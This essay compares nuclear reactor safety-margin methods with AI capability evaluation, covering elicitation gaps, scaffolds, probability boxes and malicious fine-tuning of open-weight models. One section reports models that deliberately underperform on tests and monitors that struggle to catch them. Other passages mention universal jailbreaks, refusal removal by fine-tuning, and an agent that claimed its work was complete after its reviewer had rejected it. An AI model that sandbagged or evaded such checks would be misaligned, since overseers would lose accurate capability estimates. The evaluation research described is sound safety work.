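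Uneven scrutiny can introduce a subtler bias. The guide suggests that analysts search intensively for excess conservatism to remove when a calculated radiation dose is just above a threshold of 20 millisieverts. It says a dose of 19 should stand if the calculation was demonstrably conservative. Each recommendation is sensible, but together they direct most scrutiny at unwelcome results. An AI developer that questions a bound of 62 and accepts one of 58 will tend to correct errors that overstate its models' danger and miss those that understate it. Committing to a method for the realistic analysis before seeing the score would reduce this bias.

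### When a simple bound is enough

For some reactors, a bound may be enough. *Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty-Informed Deterministic Safety Evaluation*, a 2016 paper by a consultant at BWX Technologies, a nuclear engineering company, calls the advantage of BEPU for new plants "less obvious". Owners of existing plants have used BEPU to operate more flexibly and sometimes at higher power, and the US government's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program still supports research on recovering margin from old conservative assumptions. But many new designs include features that practically eliminate fuel damage in the accidents they must withstand. Very pessimistic assumptions may then be the quickest way to show that the plant is safe. They require much less input data and, according to the paper, should shorten the regulator's review.

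The analyst still has to choose the right pessimistic assumptions. Appendix K mostly deals with what happens when water no longer covers the core, which several small reactor designs must prevent altogether. The paper therefore calls for a new technical basis for the bounding calculation, to replace a list written for older reactors. It names this approach BEPU-informed deterministic evaluation. Martin (2025), in *Preferable Applications of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty*, similarly identifies particular uses for BEPU in managing the margins of advanced reactors, alongside other methods in the safety case.

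An AI model is in a comparable position if even generous allowances leave it well below the threshold. A small model that solves 5% of the hacking tasks, and does worse on every test than an older model that passed a full assessment, is a good candidate for this. Anthropic used this kind of comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. The test must include some easier tasks, though, because a model may score zero on a very hard test even when it is close to succeeding.

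The comparison with reactors has two limits. Engineers can examine the physical features that give a new reactor its margin, whereas a model's low score may come from poor elicitation. Designers of new reactors have also often added margin, while margins have tended to shrink with each generation of frontier AI models. A simple bound is therefore most useful for smaller models and for risks where even the best models are still weak. It would have been little use for assessing GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, because the model had already reached the top score on one test.

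### Pessimism about the inputs nobody has measured

A model near the threshold needs a realistic analysis, but the developer may not have enough data for every part of it. Reactor analysts have the same problem. According to the IAEA, they tend to use best estimates for inputs with extensive data and conservative values for inputs with little. The British guide supports this mixture because it requires the analysis to be conservative overall, but not in every element.

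To decide which inputs deserve a pessimistic value, an analyst needs to know how much each one affects the result and how good the evidence for it is. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, show how to estimate the inputs' effects for a small pipe break in a reactor. They randomly varied all 46 uncertain inputs in each of 59 simulations and measured each input's correlation with the lowest water level in the core. In the most demanding case they studied, only five had a correlation of at least 0.2, including the size of the break and the delay before the main pumps stopped. With 59 runs, an input with no effect would reach that threshold by chance about one time in eight, so the method is more likely to keep an irrelevant input than to drop a very influential one.

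Their program could not calculate the temperature at small hot spots, so they lowered the temperature limit from the usual 1,200 °C to 600 °C. This was a pessimistic choice within a mostly realistic analysis. They also searched for the most damaging combination of the five inputs and reported it alongside the realistic results.

An AI evaluator could do the same with the hacking score. She would list everything that might raise it, vary each item over its plausible range, and set aside those that barely change the total. Suppose she has good records of how much earlier models gained from better prompting and how quickly scores rise each month, but only two small experiments on fine-tuning. She would use her best estimates for prompting (6 points) and progress (1 point), and the pessimistic value for fine-tuning (10 points). These bring the score to 57. The uncertainty about prompting has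 a standard deviation of 4 points, so the 95% upper value is about 64.

This is between the best-estimate analyst's 58 and the bounding analyst's 70. If fine-tuning adds 10 points, she can be 95% confident that the true value is below 64. She should report the result with that condition, because 64 is not the 95% upper value of her overall uncertainty.

The choice of which inputs to treat pessimistically can therefore decide the outcome. The developer would clear this model at 58 and restrict it at 64, and the difference comes only from whether someone considered two experiments enough evidence for a distribution. A developer could reduce the temptation to choose based on the outcome by setting a minimum amount of evidence in advance and using the pessimistic value for any important input that falls short. This would also give it a reason to collect more data.

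The pessimistic value is not always obvious, either. In the case Yu and colleagues studied most closely, the smallest breaks in the range produced the highest temperatures. Similarly, fine-tuning a model very heavily on hacking might damage other skills that an attack needs, so the most training may not produce the most dangerous model. The IAEA warns that conservative choices for different inputs can cancel each other out, and it advises against making everything conservative except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. A defender of bounding could reasonably reply that this exception covers much of AI evaluation.

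### Intervals and probability boxes

The evaluator could report only that fine-tuning adds between 0 and 10 points, instead of choosing a pessimistic value. The simplest way to calculate with such ranges is interval analysis, which adds the low ends together and the high ends together. If prompting adds 2 to 15 points, fine-tuning 0 to 10 and progress 0 to 5, a measured score of 40 becomes a range of 42 to 70.

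The top of this range is the bounding analyst's figure. The bottom shows how much of that figure comes from the allowances, but the range doesn't show whether 50 is more likely than 70. A probability box, or p-box, lets the evaluator include whatever she knows about the probabilities.

Suppose she has rough records of how much earlier models improved with better prompting. She still knows only that fine-tuning adds between 0 and 10 points, and for simplicity she ignores progress.

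| Gain from prompting | Share of earlier models | Resulting capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 70% | 40 to 56 |
| 6 to 14 | 28% | 46 to 64 |
| 22 to 30 | 2% | 62 to 80 |

To find the most favorable possibility, she puts every case at the bottom of its range. Only the last group is then above 60, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is 2%. If she puts every case at the top, the second group exceeds it too, and the chance is 30%. Repeating this for every possible score gives two curves. The true probability distribution must lie in the area between them, which is the p-box. In this example, the 95th percentile could be anywhere from 46 to 64.

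To get a single distribution, an analyst might assume that every value within each range is equally likely and that the two gains are independent. The chance of exceeding 60 would then be 4.8%, just low enough to clear the model at 95% confidence, but only because of an assumption for which the analyst has no evidence.

The p-box also shows what to study next. If better experiments showed that fine-tuning adds at most 3 points, the second group would stay below 60 and the chance of exceeding the threshold would be 2% under any assumption about the rest. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) discusses this kind of sensitivity analysis. The bounds in the example also hold if attackers who are good at prompting tend to be good at fine-tuning. In that case, a simulation that assumed independence could be misleading.

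### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

The table pairs ranges with probabilities, an arrangement called a Dempster-Shafer structure. Sandia National Laboratories' *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* describes p-boxes as the "mathematical kin" of these structures. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends Dempster-Shafer theory for discussing AI catastrophes.

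Lohn imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. But the evidence directly supports a star on only one side of the six, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief in a star. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

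In the hacking example, the Belief that the model exceeds 60 is 2% and the Plausibility is 30%. The remaining 70% is evidence that it does not.

A single probability can hide this difference. Lohn discusses a group of forecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. They might have thought that the evidence was complete and pointed 25% towards extinction and 75% against. Or they might have had almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. In Lohn's method, both positions correspond to a probability of 25%, but a policymaker would probably want to respond to them differently.

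The method gets more complicated when experts disagree. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against. If the remainder is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them. One rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4%. Another treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

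Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming and accepts that estimates of Belief may be less accurate than ordinary probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for ordinary statistics to be useful. The argument against single probabilities is therefore stronger for unprecedented catastrophes than for the hacking scores in this example.

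An estimated 2% to 30% chance of exceeding the threshold also leaves the developer to decide whether to restrict the model. If the developer always acts on the pessimistic end of the range, it is again using conservative bounds, though with a clearer record of its uncertainty.

A range is also only as accurate as its endpoints. If fine-tuning can add more than 10 points, the p-box will be wrong however carefully the analyst calculates it. A range also cannot cover outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that analysts look for more of these outcomes by systematically imagining possible catastrophes before estimating the probability and losses of each.

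## How far test results fall short of what a model can do

The gains from better prompting and tools in the hacking example were hypothetical. Researchers have measured real gains ranging from nothing to about 80 percentage points. An analyst needs to know roughly how large the gains can get to set a conservative bound, and also which gains are typical and whether the next model will resemble the last to make a best estimate.

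*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a measured success rate as belonging to a whole configuration, which includes the tasks, the information the model can see, the software around it and its budget. Let A(M, c) be the expected success rate of model M in configuration c. If c₀ is the testers' configuration, and S contains every configuration that a particular attacker could plausibly put together, the elicitation gap is:

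G = max A(M, c) over all c in S, minus A(M, c₀)

The gap therefore depends on the testers and the attacker as well as the model. Testers shrink it by improving c₀, while anyone who publishes a better technique adds to S and may widen it.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompting a model to continue when it stops early can improve its results and takes no technical skill. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave two AI agents long research projects, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. On another test, PostTrainBench, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Testers who don't do this will probably record a lower score, though any attacker could do it.

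Scaffolds take more work. They are programs that give a model tools, divide a task into steps and feed the results back to the model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a loop in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again. The second made the model write a plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

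On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, excluding runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score moved by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. The study is limited because Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off and because the simple loop came with different tools from the other two scaffolds. The tools may explain part of the difference.

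METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found almost no gap in a different comparison. Skeptics suspected that the coding products Claude Code and Codex would do much better than METR's own fairly general scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this and repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither product was clearly better.

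One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. A human attacker could accept the offer, so a fully automated test may miss some of what a person and a model can do together.

Starace measured how much a default scaffold can understate a model's capability, while METR measured how much was left to gain after engineers had already built good scaffolds. An elicitation margin should cover what remains after serious effort, and there is much less evidence about that. Some of the best comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI researchers spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure of an agent for cyber tasks. They gained nearly 10 points over their previous best scaffold with the same underlying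 model, and could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an unoptimized scaffold needed.

### Attempts, refusals and effort

A test that allows only one answer can underrate a model that would have corrected its mistake. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. The models were told whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, and feedback on correctness helped most with software repairs and expert-level questions.

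The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat scenario. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked and can try again, while someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks for a result and not know what went wrong. A larger token budget can also improve results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber tasks the best models could complete from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

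Refusals are easier to correct for. A model that declines to write an attack gets a low hacking score even if it could write one. AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of request, in every system it has tested. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Counting a refusal as a failure therefore confuses a model's safeguards with its ability. Developers can largely remove this error by testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does, but outside testers need the developer to give them one.

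Testers' effort is harder to standardize. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in their main study of task length, and did less for the others. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". In response, the institute wrote a checklist under which researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures and report negative results, which should make experiments easier to compare.

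Attackers may not need to do the work of elicitation themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had stronger models build scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. The scaffolds raised its score in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.275 (27.5 percentage points if a perfect score is 1). The ability and effort of the model that built the scaffold mattered more than the software platform. If this also works for dangerous tasks, testers can no longer assume that amateurs will elicit much less capability than professionals. The gains were smaller for stronger target models because they made fewer mistakes that a scaffold could correct.

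### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player must work out. A model's score reflects how efficiently it solves them compared with people. The software that connects the model to the games is called a harness. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

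| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize reports that the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, but these are each harness's best results and come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap was 35.9 points. The higher score also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000, so an attacker would not need a larger budget to get the benefit.

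ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it works well for that. But a safety evaluator who used it to find the most that Astra could do would have badly underestimated the model. The gap on a dangerous task could be much smaller, because these games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. Better memory would do little to raise scores on a test made of short, separate questions.

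Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, or behave differently because it recognizes it is being tested. In 2024 and 2025, researchers studied this by instructing or training models to hide abilities. AISI's report describes models that lowered their scores on dangerous tasks when told to, but performed normally on harmless ones.

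AISI tried to catch models that deliberately do badly on tests. It used monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning, and classifiers that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The classifiers worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate when a larger model did a harder task with tools, possibly because genuine mistakes look like deliberate ones. AISI also found that models trained to imitate a weaker model were harder to catch than models simply told to do badly.

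When AISI published its report, nobody had found a model deliberately underperforming without being prompted to. AISI's monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no written plans to underperform, although a few models noticed the test and acted differently. If the monitor were perfect and the transcripts independent, the rate of such plans would be below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the upper limit would be about 1.1%.

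Neither figure is strong evidence about the next model. A model that had learned to hide an ability might do so in every relevant test, so evaluators can't assume a small, steady failure rate based on earlier models. An analyst should treat deliberate underperformance as a separate possibility, with its own evidence, instead of widening the range for ordinary elicitation to cover it.

### Finding a record of past gaps

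To set a margin from experience, an analyst needs to know how earlier models were tested and how much better they later did. The published literature is a poor source for this because the models it tests are usually well behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 evaluations of language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the index, the median gap between the tested model and the best one publicly available at the time was 10.45 points, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

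Most papers did not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer the date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a ranked model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit shows how often researchers test weaker models, but not how much better those models could have performed, so 10.45 can't be used as an elicitation margin. The audit also found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was on, so a later analyst often can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better setting.

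Gains on different tests are also hard to combine, since 10 points on an easy test may mean less than 5 on a hard one. Davidson (2023) discussed this problem with "post-training enhancements", such as web browsing and step-by-step prompting, which improve a model after its initial development. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, use a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a tool improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, its gain is 5. AISI puts the gains from elicitation techniques at 5 to 20 times. That range is wide, and to apply it to a hacking score, an analyst must also know how the score rises with training compute. Eli and Joel presented their forecast as incomplete and partly guesswork.

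Gringras and Salahshoor interpret METR's 2024 experiments on post-training enhancements as showing that, for certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered more than differences between model versions. Those experiments used models much weaker than today's, so their numbers are of little use for setting a margin now.

### A fixed margin and a distribution of gaps

A developer could build its own record by retesting each model six months after release with the best methods then known. Suppose it has done this for 12 models on the same hacking test, and their scores rose by 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 13 and 16 points. A new model scores 40, and the threshold is again 60.

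To set a fixed margin, the developer might increase the largest past gain by half, because some attackers will be more patient than its testers. The margin is then 24 points, the assessed capability is 64, and the model gets stronger safeguards. The developer would add 24 points to every later model's score until it revised the rule.

A best-estimate analyst would use the whole record. The average gain is 6.5 points, so the best estimate is 46.5. If gains follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the new model's gain will be below about 15. This gives an upper value of 55, so the model needs no new safeguards.

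That calculation relies heavily on a bell curve, which may fit poorly because two of the 12 gains are well above the others. The analyst could avoid assuming any shape by using ranks. If the new model resembles a random draw from the same group, each of the 13 models is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the chance that the new one gains more than 16 points is 1/13, or about 7.7%. The developer would need 19 past models to lower this to 5%, and 59 to meet the 95/95 standard used for reactors. Frontier developers are unlikely to have 59 comparable models, and the older ones would be of little use for predicting the newest model's gain.

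The record may be misleading. It includes only gains found within six months, so a longer wait might reveal larger ones. The developer must also retest exactly the same model. AISI got stronger cyber results from a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview than from the one it had tested before release. Evaluators need to know about that improvement, but they can't attribute all of it to elicitation.

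Evaluators can also choose a margin without such a record. A comment on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests assuming that a model could do as well on messier tasks as it does on the kinds of task that developers train models on directly, where elicitation is probably good. If a model solves 65% of tidy coding problems and 40% of realistic hacking tasks, the margin would be 25 percentage points. This is a sensible rough bound if the two sets are equally difficult, but that is hard to establish.

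METR has used projected progress as a safety margin. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it aggressively extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks models can complete six months ahead, and judged that further development would still pose low risk from the threats it studied. That conclusion depended on the trend continuing, and partly on what OpenAI had told METR about its elicitation.

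### Whether past gaps predict later ones

An earlier result for a similar change allows a small test of whether gains on ARC-AGI-3 can be predicted. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations had raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. An analyst could have used this result to predict how much the same features would raise Astra's score from 62.7% at maximum effort.

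| Assumption about the gain | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Same number of points (25) | 88% |
| Same share of the missing score (29%) | 73% |
| Same multiple (2.9 times) | 181%, which is impossible |
| Actual result at maximum effort | 98.6% |

Both possible predictions are too low. The fixed margin of 24 points would also have been too small, putting Astra at 87%. Starace cites a larger gap of 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a coding benchmark, where scores ranged from 33% to 62.2% depending on elicitation, but even that would have given only 92%. This is a single comparison, and OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, whereas Astra's scores come from a more restricted set. Still, a similar test, a recent model from the same company and nearly the same change in settings were not enough for an accurate forecast.

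Gaps on other tests have moved in different directions. On a software engineering benchmark, AISI's data show that the best scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Their advantage then appeared to narrow. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy or scaffold builders had fallen behind.

The change went the other way on cyber tasks, where AISI found that many older models soon stopped improving with larger token budgets, but recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The change began around November 2025. An analyst working that October would have had a consistent record of small gains and could have reported a narrow uncertainty range with some confidence. That record was accurate for the models it covered but did not apply to the next ones.

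The available data can therefore support a rough distribution of the gap when the same team uses the same test on a series of similar models and records what it tried. When a new generation of models arrives, or the team moves to a new test, past gaps are a reason to add a margin but don't show how large it should be. A developer near a threshold would often learn more by running the test under several harnesses than by refining the statistical analysis. In Astra's case, one extra set of runs would have measured the 36-point gap, so no one would have had to guess at it.

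## What to assume about fine-tuning by attackers

A developer can also measure the effect of fine-tuning by training its own model to be as dangerous as possible and then testing it. It still has to decide which attacker to imitate, which depends partly on how attackers could access the model.

### Three routes to the weights

An attacker can try prompts and scaffolds on any model they can use. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires some form of access to them.

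| Route | Who can fine-tune | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the model | Almost nothing |
| Theft | The thieves, and everyone else if they publish the weights | Investigate and warn people |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers, on the developer's computers | Inspect their training data, test the result and close accounts |

For an open release, the assumption has to cover everyone who might ever download the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on other people's tools; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams that can retrain the whole model; and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company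 that publishes its models' weights.

Someone who can steal weights from a well-guarded company is unlikely to be an amateur, so even a realistic analyst should assume a skilled attacker. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the theft will happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists information security separately from safeguards such as filters and usage monitoring, which a thief could leave out when running a stolen copy.

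A fine-tuning service gives attackers less freedom, because they can train only in the ways it allows and don't receive a copy of the model to pass on. But Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning through such a service can still override a hosted model's safety training, so the developer should test what a customer could do through its own service. If a closed model has no such service, the allowance for fine-tuning should be zero unless someone steals the weights.

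### Removing refusals and adding ability

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to use an ability it already has, or it can improve the ability. Removing refusals is easier. Developers have tried to make safety training harder to undo, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have overcome these techniques with fewer than 100 training examples. People have already published many open-weight models with their safeguards disabled. For an open-weight release, a best estimate should therefore assume no refusals, as a conservative bound would.

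Adding ability to a model takes suitable data, computing power and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The gain also depends on what the model lacks. If it already has most of the necessary skills, a little specialist training may help a great deal, but a model that can't carry out long tasks will probably need much more than a few specialist examples.

Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's initial training data, so that attackers have less ability to unlock. This seems to last longer than refusal training, but attackers may be able to restore some of the ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a biology model whose developers had left out certain viral data, and researchers later partly restored the missing ability through fine-tuning. GovAI reports that AI coding assistants are reducing the experience in computational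 biology that such work requires.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The researchers assumed that the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They played the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good results.

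They first trained a version of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, with access to a computer terminal. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they considered the model far from the High threshold there.

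The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The biology comparison also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Much better on many tests | Slightly better on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on three; similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
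| Other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. But the model stayed below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after the researchers trained it specifically for that task.

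Fine-tuning helped less with hacking because there were no refusals to remove, and the browser was of little use. The model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using tools. Every model scored zero in simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

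Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI considered whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions were below High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

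OpenAI measured what its assumed attacker could achieve, so it did not have to guess how large an allowance to make for fine-tuning. But the result is not a true upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and simple tools, and that restoring the biology material OpenAI had filtered out might have helped.

The study also did not fine-tune the other open models. This makes those models look weaker than they could be, so it probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The estimate of added risk is therefore conservative, but the study may underestimate gpt-oss's absolute ability.

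### What outsiders questioned

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. In METR's table, the number is eight, possibly because METR considered the ninth only partly addressed.

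That one was a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model is High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap, because much of the study's reassurance comes from the comparison with o3. METR points out that o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology the month before. An outsider can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower, but can't tell how close it was to the High threshold.

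METR also noted a limit in OpenAI's choice of attacker. The threat model would not cover a biology start-up that did major retraining for its own purposes, possibly with no harmful intent, and then published the new weights.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior under realistic tampering.

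### Stronger open models in 2026

The results for gpt-oss may not apply to newer models. In July 2026 the British and American government AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

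The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The assessment does not describe any fine-tuning, so these scores are a starting point for an attacker. Fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, partly because the model was poor at long tasks. K3 seems much better at them, so specialist training might help it more, but someone would have to run the experiment to find out.

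Newer models are also becoming easier to run. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters (individual weights). It can run on two high-end desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning software released alongside the model. Fine-tuning a model this large still takes far more computing power than running it, but a few people with enough computing power could fine-tune it and many others could run the result.

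Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says a closed version of the model probably reached the company's "high risk" category in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied. That does not establish what the open version can do, but it shows how much can depend on whether safeguards survive a release.

### One expert team or a range of attackers

The bounding analyst assumes that a well-funded expert team fine-tunes the model, much as OpenAI did. The best-estimate analyst wants a distribution over attackers' skill, data, money and motives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support to both approaches, reporting that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards but that highly motivated attackers are a concern.

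In their safety case for hosted models, Clymer and colleagues show how part of such a distribution could work. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and use a distribution of the time novices would spend on an attack. If safeguards add three months of work, a novice willing to spend only two will give up. Their method does not cover open weights, where one person can remove the safeguards and save everyone else the time.

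Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that scores 40 in the hacking test when it does not refuse. To keep the example simple, leave out better prompting, whose gains may overlap with those from fine-tuning, and later progress. The developer believes that attackers would get these results:

| Attackers | Share | Gain from fine-tuning | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add no ability | 71% | 0 | 40 |
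| Use public tools and data | 20% | 6 | 46 |
| Professional teams | 6% | 15 | 55 |
| Well-funded teams with their own data | 3% | 30 | 70 |

Tse and colleagues propose three responses: publish the weights, restrict or stage access, or suspend the release. Suppose the developer publishes below 50, restricts access from 50 to 60, and suspends the release above 60.

| Figure used | Capability | Decision |
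|---|---|---|
| Mean | 43 | Publish |
| 95th percentile | 55 | Restrict access |
| Worst case | 70 | Suspend |

The mean gain is 3 points, the same as the best-estimate analyst's figure in the original hacking example. The bounding analyst in that example allowed 10 points, which would be too low for 9% of these attackers.

The mean is a poor guide to this decision because an attacker who reaches 70 is just as dangerous when many others stay at 40. The 95th percentile also means something different here than in reactor analysis, where a single accident has a 5% chance of exceeding the temperature limit if 5% of calculated temperatures exceed it. If 3% of attackers can reach 70, some of them probably will. The chance that at least one can is about 50% among 23 attackers drawn independently from this population, and about 95% among 100.

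A realistic analysis needs to account for the number of attackers, their motives, and how their skill is distributed. A well-funded team might not want to cause a disaster, or might already be able to cause one without the model. There is little evidence about these factors. OpenAI's study measured what one kind of team could do to one model, but it did not estimate how many such teams exist or what they want.

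### When one person shares the result

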